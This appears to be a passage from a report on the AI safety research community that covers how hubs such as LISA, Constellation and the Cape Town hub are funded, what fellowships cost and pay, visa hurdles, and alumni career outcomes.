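In 2025, SFF introduced the matching pledge, a promise to add to other people's donations at a set rate, such as one dollar for every dollar, up to a limit. It recommended $919,000 for FAR.AI, which runs FAR Labs, but $719,000 of that was a matching pledge. At a one-to-one rate, FAR.AI would have to raise another $719,000 to receive it all. Only $36,000 of the Singapore hub's grant depended on other donors, perhaps because a young organisation would have found them harder to attract.

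The pledge lets SFF ask recipients to find other supporters, a condition that does not appear in Coefficient's published grants. SFF wanted to encourage other donors and make organisations more independent. But a hub's staff have to spend time on fundraising, and a large donor such as Coefficient could satisfy the condition alone.

The table above leaves out FAR.AI's grant and Lightcone Infrastructure's $1.3 million. Both were general support for organisations that do much besides running a building, and there is no way to tell how much went towards FAR Labs or Lighthaven.

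### Fees, and where members get the money

Trajectory Labs gives its members free desks, so it depends on donors or other income. At FAR Labs, long-term members should in principle pay for the space they use, but FAR.AI publishes no prices. Short visits are free, so someone still has to cover their cost.

Fees seem to be the most independent kind of income, but only if the members' own money comes from different places. Paying members can leave, so the hub has to provide an office they want, and losing one member is much less serious than losing the main funder.

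Open Philanthropy granted the Oxford AI Safety Initiative, a student-led group, £14,500 for access fees to a shared office in Oxford. By September 2025 the support had grown to two grants totalling £23,575, according to Good Ventures. The office could record these payments as user fees, even though the money came through the student group from the largest philanthropic funder in the field.

The office may already have had the same funder. Open Philanthropy's *Effective Ventures Foundation Office Space 2023* describes a grant of £244,000 for an office in Oxford. *Effective Ventures Foundation — Office Space*, an entry on Longterm Wiki, a site that compiles grant records, lists a larger grant of £1.5 million from December 2022 for a space shared by the Future of Humanity Institute and several other organisations, but the site marks the entry as having failed a check against its source. It is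 unclear whether either grant paid for the office that charged the students, but if one did, Open Philanthropy funded both the office and the students' access to it.

The same thing probably happens at LISA with larger sums. ARENA, a training programme that works there, got £845,790 from Open Philanthropy in January 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator — AI Safety Technical Program (2025)*. MATS, another tenant at the time, received $660,000 for research projects in its winter 2024–25 programme. Any rent they paid LISA could have come out of this money. If Open Philanthropy had withdrawn from the field, LISA might have lost its grant and some of its best tenants at the same time.

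LISA's newer tenants would help its independence a little. SFF recommended $783,000 for Tarbell and $572,000 for IAPS in 2025, so at least some of their money comes from Tallinn. Apollo Research sells monitoring products and could pay rent from that revenue. Judging a hub's independence requires knowing where its fee-paying members get their money, and hubs don't publish this.

A funder might prefer to give students money for fees because the students can then choose their own office, and offices have to compete for them. There is nothing improper about this, but a hub that gets half its income from fees isn't necessarily half independent, because the fees may also come from its funder.

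### Public money

The African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security is the clearest case of a publicly funded hub. Canada's International Development Research Centre and Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office fund it through their AI for Development programme (AI4D). AI4D's *Launch of the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security* (2025) does not state the amount or duration of the funding.

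It gives more detail on what the governments hope to get. Emily Middleton, a senior official at Britain's technology department, wanted the hub to be a centre for African-led research that other G20 countries could learn from. Rachel Adams, who heads the Global Center on AI Governance and was a lead drafter of the African Union's AI strategy, connected the hub's work to that strategy. The hub is also meant to cover deliberate attacks on AI systems, as well as accidents and other harms. A development agency has good reasons to ask for these things. Coefficient, by contrast, asks LISA to support the AI safety community in London and help other projects with infrastructure.

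AI Safety South Africa, the other Cape Town organisation, won $134,000 from the UK government's AI Security Institute, through its Challenge Fund, for research on the science of evaluations. That is more than the $117,000 in general support it had received from Open Philanthropy, the field's dominant philanthropy. The $117,000 figure comes from the organisation's fundraising page on Manifund, a website where anyone can see and fund proposed projects.

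The two grants also show the usual trade-off between freedom in spending and diversity of funding. AI Safety South Africa could spend Open Philanthropy's money on its staff or office. The British institute was paying for work on a particular research question, and a hub can't easily use a grant like that to cover its running costs between projects.

### AI companies and the donors of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic presumably pay Constellation for its help with their research fellowships, but neither the price nor the terms are public. Such an arrangement gives a company much more control than a general grant would, because the company can choose the fellows, decide what they work on, and end the contract when the programme no longer suits it.

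Some company money may also reach hubs through their tenants, as when an AI developer pays a tenant to test its models and the tenant pays the hub for desks. This seems fairly harmless, since the developer doesn't deal with the hub. A direct grant would be more awkward for a hub whose researchers are supposed to criticise that company.

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, gave nothing to AI safety in 2025, but the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimated that the foundation would give about $250 million in 2026. Its interests in this area are biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. A hub could fit under model safety, though a funder with these priorities might prefer to support particular research projects.

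The *Bulletin* lists several other donors that are new or growing quickly:

- Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, directed about $60 million in 2025 and might direct $350 million in 2026. The second figure is a projection from the first half of the year.
- Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit interested in preventing misuse and in cooperation between advanced AI systems, planned to increase its giving from $30 million to $100 million.
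- Lightcone Commons, which Oliver Habryka announced in 2026, expected to distribute $20 million. It uses SFF's selection method, but with shorter applications and four rounds a year.
- BlueDot Impact, a tenant of LISA in early 2025, has started giving fast grants to individuals and new projects, and expected to distribute $4 million.

None of these donors appears to have published a grant to a hub in 2026. Some may still have made one, since the *Bulletin* gives totals rather than recipients. Lightcone Commons wasn't due to issue its first recommendations until 23 October. Its initial money comes from Tallinn, Moskovitz and the Long-Term Future Fund, which mostly supports individuals and small projects. If Lightcone Commons funded a hub, a new evaluator would assess the hub, but some of the money would come from the same donors as before.

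If the *Bulletin*'s forecasts are right, Coefficient's share of the giving will fall from nearly three-quarters in 2025 to a little over half in 2026, even though its own grants will grow from $400 million to $1 billion.

### What a place in Cape Town costs

AI Safety South Africa's fundraising page for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship includes a rare published budget. It put the cost of one fellow for three months at about $20,500. The page gives percentages, which come to the following amounts:

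| Item | Share | Amount per fellow |
|---|---|---|
| Stipend | 46% | $9,430 |
| Accommodation | 10% | $2,050 |
| Research managers' salaries | 9% | $1,845 |
| Fiscal sponsor's charge | 8% | $1,640 |
| Reserve | 6% | $1,230 |
| Travel | 5% | $1,025 |
| Other operating costs | 4% | $820 |
| Meals | 4% | $820 |
| Retreat | 3% | $615 |
| Computing | 2% | $410 |
| Office space | 2% | $410 |
| Memorabilia | 1% | $205 |

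For a programme like AI Safety South Africa's, the main question is who will pay the researchers, because office space is among the smallest expenses. For each fellow, the organisation planned to spend 23 times as much on the stipend as on office space, and half as much on souvenirs as on office space. Even if office rent were five times higher, a fellow's place would cost only 8% more.

The budget includes nothing for the mentors, whose employers abroad were in effect donating their time. If Cape Town had to hire its own senior researchers, each place would cost considerably more.

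When the page went up, the organisers had $30,000 from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors for urgent projects. The Cooperative AI Foundation had pledged another $100,000 on condition that they raise $35,000 more, though the organisers expected it to drop the condition. The two sums would pay for six fellows. The organisers wanted 12 to 15, so that each fellow would have more colleagues, and in the end they had ten places. Ten would have cost $205,000 at the budgeted price.

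The nearest published comparison is Constellation's Astra Fellowship in Berkeley. According to a 2026 listing, the fellowship lasts five months and provides each fellow with a stipend of $8,400 a month and about $15,000 a month for computing. That comes to about $117,000 per fellow, excluding Constellation's spending on staff, food and office space.

| Cost per fellow per month | Cape Town | Berkeley (Astra) |
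|---|---|---|
| Stipend | $3,143 | $8,400 |
| Accommodation and meals | $957 | Not stated |
| Computing or research budget | $137 | About $15,000 |
| Published total | $6,833 | About $23,400, without staff or office |

Most of the difference is spending on computing. A fellow who trains or tests large models can easily spend more on computing than on rent, whether in Cape Town or California. A fairer comparison is what each fellow has to live on. In Cape Town, the stipend, accommodation and meals together come to about $4,100 a month, roughly half of Astra's stipend. Cape Town therefore seems much cheaper for research that needs little computing, such as theory, but for large experiments the saving would be a small part of the total cost.

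There is no good estimate of the cost per place in London. ARENA's grant is for a programme based there, but we can't calculate a cost per place without the number of participants or the length of time the grant covers.

### The loss of the FTX Future Fund

For most of 2022, hubs had a second large philanthropic funder, the FTX Future Fund, which opened that February with money from the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In November FTX went bankrupt and the fund's staff resigned. Organisations with unpaid grants lost them, and those that had already received money had to worry that the bankruptcy estate would try to reclaim it.

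The Lightcone Offices closed four months after FTX collapsed, although Habryka's reasons went well beyond money. The proposed winter office in Cape Town never opened. The collapse also undermined Ben Pace's old admissions rule at the Lightcone Offices, which had counted major FTX funding as a sign of good standing.

Open Philanthropy was already paying for offices before FTX collapsed and its funding stopped. In August 2022 it granted $250,000 to rent and refurbish a temporary office for Harvard's AI safety group, according to Longterm Wiki's *Centre for Effective Altruism — Harvard AI Safety Office*. But its grants to Constellation, LISA and Trajectory Labs all came after the collapse, when a hub it turned down had few other funders to ask.

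### Does one funder shape what hubs study?

Critics can object to this dependence even if Coefficient never tells anyone what to research, because a funder can shape a field just by choosing whom to support. If Coefficient pays for a hub, the training programmes inside it and many of the individual researchers, few people it considers unpromising will work there. Those who do work there will tend to share its views on which risks matter, and they may not notice this because nobody has forbidden them anything. Researchers may also avoid criticising a funder they will need again within a year.

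There is no direct evidence that this has happened at a hub. Such evidence would be hard to find, since projects that people never propose leave no record. The published grants are compatible with funders exerting little control. Most of LISA's money came as general support, and its tenants range from an interpretability start-up to a programme for journalists.

Comparing hubs with different funders suggests, but does not prove, that funders influence research agendas. LISA receives money from Coefficient and mostly houses people who work on the risks of advanced AI. The African Hub receives money from two development agencies and concentrates on harms in African countries. Each hub's agenda suits its funders, but LISA's founders and the African Hub's leaders held their views before the money arrived. The funders may have found people who already agreed with them.

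The usual reply is that few others would have paid. LISA wrote in an early strategy document that London had many advantages for AI safety but had seen little investment in shared infrastructure. LISA was asking for support, so it had a reason to describe the gap as large. SFF's 2025 list is better evidence, because its dozens of recipients don't include Constellation, LISA or Trajectory Labs, though those three may not have applied. Sun tried to raise $20,000 for a nonprofit in Singapore and fell well short.

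The Cape Town fellowship is a partial exception, since it raised its first $130,000 from two smaller funders, but that paid for only about ten people for three months. Renting four floors in Berkeley takes much more money, and it is hard to see who else would have given Constellation $3 million in 2023.

This reply explains why the hubs took the money, but it doesn't make their dependence safe. A dominant funder can also discourage others, because a donor with $50,000 to give may reasonably assume that Coefficient will pay for any hub worth funding. SFF's matching pledges are meant to address this. The reply has also become weaker with time. If the new donors do give hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026, established hubs will have less excuse for relying on one large supporter.

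The risk of suddenly losing funding is easier to demonstrate than an influence on research topics, because it has already happened with FTX. Coefficient is much more stable than a cryptocurrency exchange, but it could still change its priorities, and a hub's tenants would then run short of money in the same month. A second funder would help, as would longer grants from Coefficient, which has already committed to four years of funding at the University of Oxford.

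## How do visiting programmes and residencies work?

Most programmes that bring researchers to hubs either host people who already have an income or pay newcomers a stipend. GovAI and MATS also offer longer stays on a full salary, during which researchers largely choose their own work.

The table below compares the latest terms that eight programmes' hosts had published by late 2026. OpenAI runs one programme, and hubs and other nonprofits run the rest.

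| Programme | Length | Who may apply | Pay | Housing and travel | Mentoring | Cohort size | Visa help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constellation Visiting Fellowship (Berkeley) | 3–6 months | People working full-time on AI safety | None | Host pays for both | No assigned mentor | Not stated | Guidance only |
| Constellation Astra Fellowship (Berkeley) | About 5 months | People moving into AI safety | $8,400 a month | Not stated | Weekly meetings with a mentor | Not stated | Support for exchange and student visas |
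| Meridian Visiting Researcher Programme (Cambridge) | 3–12 months | Researchers in AI safety or moving into it | None advertised | Some relocation support | Research manager | Not stated | Help with costs and paperwork |
| GovAI Research Scholar (London or Washington) | 12 months | People who know something about AI governance | £75,000–103,500 a year in London, $100,000–165,000 in Washington | Not stated | Supervisor, usually weekly, and a separate mentor | Not stated | Sponsorship in Britain, rarely in the US |
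| MATS Residency (London, Berkeley or Washington) | 6–24 months | Researchers and founders with their own plan | $155,000–285,000 a year | Up to $25,000 for relocation | Advisers, with a review about every 12 weeks | Up to 30 a year | Support where needed |
| Singapore AI Safety Fellowship | About 11 weeks | Researchers with a strong technical record | SGD 5,000 a month | Host pays for both | Weekly meetings with a mentor | Not stated | Not stated |
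| PIBBSS Fellowship (Cape Town) | About 3 months | Mainly doctoral and postdoctoral researchers from other fields | $3,000 a month | Housing and a return flight | One mentor each | About 20 | Letters for short-term visas |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship (Berkeley or remote) | Nearly 5 months | Researchers and engineers outside OpenAI | Stipend, amount not stated | Not stated | OpenAI staff | Not stated | Not stated |

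GovAI's "visiting position" is a job with a pension and 33 days of paid holiday. Only MATS and PIBBSS give a cohort size, so the total number of people who go through these programmes each year cannot be calculated.

### Visitors who bring their own work

Constellation's visiting fellows come from nonprofits, universities, AI companies, think tanks and governments, and continue their existing projects in Berkeley. Constellation accepts a new group every quarter and sets no compulsory activities. It prefers fellows to stay for the whole period but lets them arrive late or leave early. Fellows can spend at most six months there in any two years.

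An unpaid residency makes sense for visitors whose employer or funder is already paying them. Constellation asks applicants to say if they couldn't afford to come without financial support, and may arrange a paid residency or help them find money. It doesn't say how many people it has helped this way.

Meridian accepts a wider range of people. Its *Visiting Researcher* advertisement invites established AI safety researchers, doctoral students, professors who want to add AI safety to their research, and graduates of programmes such as MATS and ARENA who hope to do research full-time. Visitors meet a research manager regularly, present their work and get help with publishing it. The advertisement reports that visitors achieve more in a few months there than in a year alone. It gives no figures, and people who move to Cambridge to finish a project might have had a productive few months anyway.

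Many people on Meridian's list would arrive without a salary, so Meridian helps them get a grant. Meridian and Cambridge AI Safety Hub planned the first version of the programme for April 2025, as a one-week event for about 30 researchers. Participants would spend two days meeting possible collaborators, form teams on the third day and write a proposal in the rest of the week. Open Philanthropy was accepting applications for $40 million in research grants until three days after the week ended. Anyone who won funding could come back and work at Meridian.

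A commenter from MATS doubted that Meridian's week-long programme would help most MATS alumni. He said 81% of those who had applied for independent research grants had received one or equivalent contract work from an AI company. He thought longer programmes would help alumni more. Meridian's team agreed that a week couldn't replace several months of support, but hoped to introduce researchers who would otherwise never have met. They also wanted Cambridge to complement Berkeley and London, and to offer visitors "stable and funded" positions later.

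By early 2026 Meridian offered the longer stays, though still without advertised pay, and kept the week of grant-writing. According to *AI Safety Research Accelerator*, a listing with an AI-written summary, Meridian considers everyone who attends that week for the longer programme and can act as their fiscal sponsor. In effect, Meridian tries to help people without an income get their own funding for a longer visit.

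### Newcomers who get a stipend and a mentor

Constellation doesn't require Astra fellows to have worked on AI safety before, but its *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* asks for strong Python programming and a basic knowledge of machine learning and AI safety. Applicants go through an initial screening, a coding test, work tests and an interview. Constellation also checks their references and encourages them to include one from somebody in its own network, which outsiders will find harder to get even if they program just as well.

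Organisations taking part in the Astra programme propose projects, and each fellow settles on one with a mentor. The fellow then has one weekly meeting with the mentor and another with a research manager.

The choice of mentors has a large effect on what fellows study. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* page lists 11 mentors for technical research, five of them from Redwood Research, which used to run Constellation. Of the 34 mentors for strategy and governance, 13 work at Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder. Fellows can learn from these 13 what the funder thinks is missing, which would be useful to anyone starting an organisation. But fellows who may later need a grant from Coefficient have a reason to pick questions its staff will like.

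The other two paid programmes expect more research experience. The Singapore AI Safety Hub (SASH) wants fellows who have done strong technical work and are comfortable working across cultures and disciplines. Fellows can spend up to US$30,000 on computing for a project, and can produce a paper, a policy brief or a blog post at the end. SASH says Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS and is a trustee of LISA, advises the fellowship.

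PIBBSS looks for people who are new to AI safety but experienced in another subject, such as neuroscience, evolutionary biology or philosophy. Applicants don't need a project in mind. During the interviews, PIBBSS helps them develop a proposal and matches them with a mentor.

### Salaried stays at GovAI and MATS

GovAI's Research Scholars can do policy or technical research, advise officials or start a new project. Past scholars have gone on secondment to governments, and one founded an organisation for talks between countries on AI governance. Scholars have one-year contracts that can't be renewed, but they can apply for longer posts at GovAI.

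GovAI has recently raised the top of its pay range for research scholars. *Research Scholar* (2026), an advertisement from July, offers up to £103,500 in London and $165,000 in Washington, compared with £95,000 and $150,000 on an older version of GovAI's *Research Scholar* page. Applicants don't need a degree. GovAI tests their abstract reasoning, pays them for one or two pieces of sample work and interviews the best of them twice.

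GovAI's scholars usually work in London or Washington, but it considers people elsewhere and gives remote staff £4,500 a year for a shared office. A remote scholar could spend that on a desk at a hub, which would give the hub a paying member and GovAI a contact there.

The MATS Residency can last up to two years, and its lowest salary is about $12,900 a month, roughly one and a half times Astra's stipend. Salaries alone for thirty residents would cost about $4.7 million to $8.6 million a year. Applications for the first intake closed on 31 October 2026, and MATS expected to choose residents by the end of the year and start the residency in early 2027, so there are no results yet.

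MATS offers three tracks:

- Bridge is for people who need time to build up a body of research before their next job, including those moving from another field.
- Anchor is a two-year staff research post for people who might otherwise do a doctorate or a postdoc.
- Incubation is for founders who want to test a plan for an organisation or a research programme.

Every applicant proposes their own work. MATS describes its advisers as a resource and leaves residents in charge of their research, though Anchor residents get a fuller assessment after 12 months. MATS also asks applicants what they would do if they were not accepted. Comparing those answers with what rejected applicants actually did would give it much better evidence of the residency's effect than testimonials do.

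### OpenAI's Safety Fellowship

OpenAI (2026) announced its fellowship in April as a pilot programme for researchers, engineers and practitioners outside the company. It overlaps with Astra. Both run from September 2026 to February 2027, fellows from both can work at Constellation, and Constellation handles enquiries from OpenAI's applicants. Astra's list of technical mentors includes two people from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, all of whom take part through their companies' own fellowships.

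OpenAI has more control over its fellows' research than Constellation does over its visitors' work. OpenAI set the priorities, which include safety evaluations, serious misuse and the oversight of AI agents, and its staff mentor the fellows. Fellows must produce substantial work, such as a paper or a dataset. They get credits for using OpenAI's models but no access to its internal systems, so they can test a released model but presumably can't examine how OpenAI is training the next one.

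According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026), OpenAI announced the fellowship on social media hours after The New Yorker reported that the company had dissolved two safety teams and stopped listing safety among its most significant activities in a tax filing. OpenAI had probably been preparing the fellowship for some time, since it needed an arrangement with Constellation, although the timing looks bad. A better reason for caution is that a fellow who hopes for a job at OpenAI has little incentive to publish findings that embarrass it.

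### What three months costs a researcher with no employer

To make the programmes easier to compare, suppose a researcher with no employer has to spend $1,500 a month while away, on things such as rent at home, health insurance and weekend meals. This figure is only an example. The table shows what would be left after three months, before tax.

| Programme | Pay | Rent near the hub | Left after $4,500 of other costs |
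|---|---|---|---|
| Constellation Visiting Fellowship | $0 | $0 | –$4,500 |
| PIBBSS Fellowship | $9,000 | $0 | $4,500 |
| Singapore AI Safety Fellowship | About $11,500 | $0 | About $7,000 |
| Astra Fellowship | $25,200 | About $5,100 | About $15,600 |

The Singapore figure is based on an exchange rate of 1.3 Singapore dollars to the US dollar and three full months' pay, though the fellowship is slightly shorter. The Astra figure covers three of the programme's five months and is based on a room at $1,700 a month, the middle of the range in ES and Vaidehi's 2022 guide to Berkeley. Rents have probably risen since then.

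Meridian isn't in the table because it doesn't say how much relocation support it gives. A visitor with no grant would be at least $4,500 short, plus any rent and food in Cambridge that Meridian didn't cover. A grant of, say, $15,000 for the three months would probably be enough. For somebody without an employer, going to Meridian therefore depends largely on finding a funder.

GovAI offers a summer fellowship in London as a shorter alternative to its one-year post. Opportunities for Everyone's *Applications are now open for the fully funded GovAI Summer Fellowship 2026* lists a £12,000 stipend for three months, help with travel costs and free weekday lunches. The terms don't mention housing, and London rent could easily take a third of the stipend.

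A stay at Constellation in Berkeley costs an independent researcher $4,500 but may cost a salaried one almost nothing, since a nonprofit employee keeps their pay, does the same job from Berkeley and lives rent-free. Visitors are therefore likely to be employees, doctoral students with funding, grant holders and people with savings. An independent researcher who could afford the stay would also need to be working full-time on AI safety already.

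Stipends make a stay possible for many more people, such as recent graduates and people between jobs. But the paid fellowships are full-time, so anyone with a permanent job has to take several months' leave or resign. Researchers with families may find any of the short programmes difficult. Of the eight, only the two salaried ones seem to advertise help for families. GovAI has a childcare budget of £5,000 a year, and MATS's relocation money can cover a partner and children.

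### Visas

Visa rules may prevent a foreign researcher from taking a place they have won. In the United States, Constellation supports Astra fellows who need a J-1 exchange visitor visa. It also accepts foreign students already in the country on F-1 visas if they can get permission, including their university's approval, for practical training during or after their degree. A researcher abroad with no place at an American university would depend on the J-1.

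GovAI can sponsor visas in Britain, but only in exceptional cases in the United States, so its Washington jobs are mostly for people who can already work there. MATS, by contrast, ran its autumn 2026 fellowship in both Berkeley and London but announced immigration support only for Berkeley. Candidates who need a visa therefore need to check each programme's terms, because even two hosts in the same city may not offer the same help.

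British visa requirements depend on whether a visitor will do research or only attend meetings. Imperial College London's *2026 call for global researcher short visits* tells people who come only for meetings, workshops and events to get a Standard Visitor visa. Those who will also do research need clearance from ATAS, a security check on foreign researchers in certain subjects, unless they are visiting the medical faculty or the business school. Clearance can take up to three months and is needed before applying for the visa, so the paperwork for a three-month stay could take longer than the stay itself.

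Imperial wrote this guidance for its own visitors, and the rules may differ for a stay at Meridian or LISA, which are not universities. *Visiting Researcher*, another listing with an AI-written summary, says that Meridian helps with visa costs and processing but that the British government makes the final decision. GovAI sponsors three-month work visas for its summer fellows. For part of the processing time, fellows have to stay in the country where they applied, which is awkward for someone with other work abroad.

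Some programmes plan to select participants only a couple of months before they start. OpenAI promised decisions by 25 July for a start on 14 September, about seven weeks later, and PIBBSS promised them by mid-September for a fellowship in Cape Town that began in November. Neither programme takes place in Britain, but a similar timetable there wouldn't leave enough time for a three-month security check.

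PIBBSS accepts applicants from all countries and can provide letters to support a short-term visa, but South Africa decides whether to grant it. The Cooperative AI Foundation's earlier fellowship in Cape Town had participants from Sudan, China and India, whose citizens often struggle to get visas.

Remote fellows avoid the problem but miss most of what a hub offers. OpenAI lets its fellows work remotely. Constellation will consider it for Astra in rare cases, but its visiting fellows have to come to Berkeley.

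### How a stay could carry ideas between places

Visitors with jobs elsewhere can bring projects that people at the hub may not know about, and take home what they learn there. Constellation's six-month limit makes them more likely to go home, since anyone who wants to remain in the office after that has to find another way to stay. A professor from a city with no hub might spread more new ideas than a visitor from another hub, because the professor's colleagues at home would have had fewer chances to hear those ideas.

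Newcomers bring less AI safety research with them, and many have no colleagues in the field to go back to. They mainly learn from a mentor and take that knowledge to their next job, which could be in the same building or on another continent. PIBBSS fellows, however, also bring methods from their own sciences. A neuroscientist who returns to a university laboratory after a stay in Cape Town could interest people there in AI safety who would never apply to a fellowship.

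Mentors can also connect places without anyone moving, because the same person can discuss the same problems with fellows in separate programmes. According to its *Safe AI Forum* page, MATS offers fellows one or two hours a week with mentors who work on subjects such as how China and Western countries could cooperate in an AI emergency. One of those mentors, Yawen Duan, is also on Astra's list of mentors, along with four colleagues from the Safe AI Forum.

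Mentors from Oxford, Tsinghua and Fudan can advise fellows in Singapore every week, presumably often by video. Weekly advice is enough to redirect a project, but ideas will mostly pass from mentor to fellow, because a mentor who talks to one fellow by video learns little about what everyone else at the hub is doing. If SASH paid for each mentor to spend even a week in Singapore, the mentors could meet the other fellows and one another.

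After holding its fellowship in London in the summer of 2026, PIBBSS planned to move the whole programme to Cape Town for the next one, from November to February. It advertised the Cape Town fellowship as the first in the southern hemisphere. This must mean PIBBSS's own first, because the city had already hosted the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship, which used PIBBSS's method.

The benefit to Cape Town depends on how much the fellows mix with people who live there. About 20 researchers and regular speakers would add a lot to a small hub for three months, but most of them will probably leave in February. A local student who meets a mentor or joins a project could benefit for longer.

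MATS residents will be able to move between the programme's offices in London, Berkeley and Washington. They have to work in person for at least a third of the residency but have no fixed base, so a resident could start a project near Apollo Research in London and finish it near Redwood Research in Berkeley. A foreign resident might need permission to work in two countries, though, and it isn't yet clear how many residents will move.

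### Agreements between hubs

Hubs have published very few direct agreements with one another. The clearest is between Constellation and LISA. Astra fellows who live in Britain can work from LISA instead of travelling to Berkeley, while Constellation provides the programme. This brings Constellation's projects and mentors into the London office, but those fellows spend less time with the researchers in Berkeley. Constellation doesn't say how many fellows have done this, or mention offering LISA's members places in Berkeley in return.

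Mox, the shared office in San Francisco, has a guest programme that lets staff of organisations it admires use the office free twice a month, with the same access as full members. Mox listed GovAI, Redwood Research, FAR.AI and Lightcone Infrastructure among its partners, and said it particularly wanted to meet people from Washington, London and other hubs. A GovAI researcher visiting California could therefore work there for a day or two. Under the published offer, Mox doesn't ask its partners to host Mox members in return.

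Other visits need no exchange agreement, since FAR Labs and LISA both take short-term visitors. When it opened, LISA expected many applications from researchers in the United States or Europe to use its London office briefly, and said that resident researchers could host visitors. Researchers who already know people at a hub can probably arrange a stay with a few emails, so a formal exchange would matter more to those who don't.

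No two hubs have published an agreement to swap staff regularly. A swap would be fairly cheap if each hub kept paying its own people and lent the other a desk. For instance, an events manager from Toronto could spend a month at LISA while someone from LISA helped in Toronto. Small hubs may still find this difficult, because losing one of five staff for a month leaves a lot of work undone.

Governments have announced plans that go further. The UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership* (2024) includes a plan for secondments, priority access to British computing for both countries' researchers, and a joint research programme. Mitacs, a Canadian nonprofit that arranges research placements, took part in the related exchange scheme. In Mitacs' *UK–Canada Partnership Creates Artificial Intelligence Safety Exchange Program*, Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary,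 said the scheme would let researchers from the two countries work closely together. Neither announcement gives hubs a role, although LISA had opened the previous autumn and Toronto already had a small AI safety office.

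## Where do people go after a stay at a hub?

Hubs have few formal exchange agreements, so most movement between them depends on where people can find work and get a visa after a stay. Several training programmes publish figures on their alumni's careers. Most alumni seem to keep working on AI safety, but the figures rarely include the city where alumni work.

### What the programmes report

The table compares results from MATS, LASR Labs, GovAI and ARENA. Each organisation counted its own alumni.

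| Programme | People counted | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, first four cohorts | 72 who answered a 2024 survey (46%) | A job or internship in AI alignment or control, or independent alignment research | 78% |
| MATS extension, spring 2024 | 18 of 36, about five months later | Full-time work on AI safety | 61% |
| MATS, all who finished before 2025 | Not stated | Work on AI safety or security | 80% |
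| LASR Labs, earlier cohorts | Not stated | Having gone on to work in AI safety or security | 90% |
| GovAI fellowships | Not stated | A longer-term role in AI governance a year later | About 60% |
| ARENA, autumn 2024 | 33, at the end of the course | A full-time AI safety job | 4 people (12%) |
| ARENA, autumn 2025 | 27, on the last day | A confirmed offer of full-time technical AI safety work within four months | 4 people (15%) |

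The 2024 MATS survey is the easiest to assess because it has a response rate. If the 72 respondents were 46% of the alumni, there were about 157 alumni. The true share working on alignment could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the nonrespondents did, to 90%, if all of them did. The survey alone can't narrow this range, though people who have left a field usually have less reason to answer questions about it.

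The 78% also includes 29% who were doing independent research. Some may have had secure grants and a clear plan, while others were probably still looking for a job. One respondent had spent years applying for any AI safety position that fitted their circumstances and found living on short grants too stressful.

MATS later put the share at 80% for everyone who had finished before 2025, including more than 200 people at employers such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and Redwood Research. About 10% had co-founded a start-up that was still active. MATS doesn't appear to have published its method, but after the 2024 survey it said it was looking up where each alumnus worked, which is usually public. The newer figure may be based on that research. Looking people up avoids the problem of missing replies, but the result still depends on which jobs are counted as safety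 work.

That decision can be difficult. MATS generally counted people on safety teams at AI companies as working on alignment. It listed three early alumni who classified their own work as AI capabilities. Two of them worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Only one of the three answered in time to be included in the published statistics. Someone who thinks Anthropic makes the world safer might count all three as successes, while Habryka, who closed the Lightcone Offices partly over doubts of this kind, presumably wouldn't.

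MATS found less favourable results when it followed up on its extension, which gave 36 people another four months to finish their research. Of the 18 it reached, three had no paid position. Most participants had hoped to join a frontier lab, a company that develops the most advanced AI models, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to join one and did. One person took a technical job unrelated to safety at such a company. MATS gives the share working at safety organisations as 6% in one place and about 17% in another, a difference of two people.

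MATS surveyed its alumni again in 2025 and got 123 replies. In an unsigned analysis, MATS treats the results as an upper limit, because engaged and successful alumni were more likely to take part. The analysis's figures for employers are too inconsistent to use, because the share of alumni at AI safety organisations is 50 to 80% or more in the text but at least 83% for every cohort in the table.

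LASR Labs reports the highest percentage but gives the least detail. Its alumni have gone to the UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research, OpenAI and Coefficient Giving, and some are doing doctorates, but it doesn't give the number of alumni or explain how it traced them. "Gone on to work" could also include someone who spent six months in AI safety and then left, whereas the MATS figures describe current work.

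GovAI's figure is lower, at 60%, but its measure is much stricter. It doesn't count alumni as successes if they are in temporary jobs, in graduate school or working on AI safety outside governance. An alumnus doing technical research at Anthropic could therefore count as a success for MATS or LASR but not for GovAI. GovAI has now built its first comprehensive database of alumni careers, which should allow it to publish several measures side by side.

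ARENA's results mostly show what participants intended to do. At the end of the 2025 course, 23 of the 27 were applying for full-time safety jobs or planning to. Few could be expected to have found one during a five-week course, so a survey a year later would be far more informative.

Smaller programmes give less detail. PIBBSS says past fellows have gone to Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford, Harvard and Google, but doesn't give the share that went to each. The Cooperative AI Foundation's article on the Cape Town fellowship doesn't say where any of the ten fellows went next, though it refers readers to a separate impact report. The fellowship is so recent that even a complete list would mainly show first jobs.

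### How much the results reveal about place

The results above don't show how many alumni changed city or country, or how many went home. Their employers' names don't show this either, because Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Apollo Research all have staff in both the Bay Area and London. The 200 or more MATS alumni at well-known employers could therefore be split between the two places in almost any proportion.

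The MATS extension is the best evidence on movement between hubs. After the main ten-week programme in Berkeley, participants could continue at LISA in London, at FAR Labs in Berkeley or remotely. About 16 chose LISA, 16 worked remotely and four chose FAR Labs.

Visas were one reason people went to London for the extension. According to MATS, a foreigner could get permission to do independent research there for up to six months, but could usually visit the United States for only three. London was also the extension's traditional base, so people went there to stay with their cohort, and some had mentors in nearby time zones. Remote participants mostly cited visas and personal reasons, though some who lived in the United States also preferred working remotely to going to Berkeley.

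Of those who signed up for LISA, 58% worked there regularly, 25% went less often and 17% hardly went. MATS recorded where people worked during the extension, but not where they had lived before Berkeley or where they went after London. So British participants who went to LISA may have been returning home.

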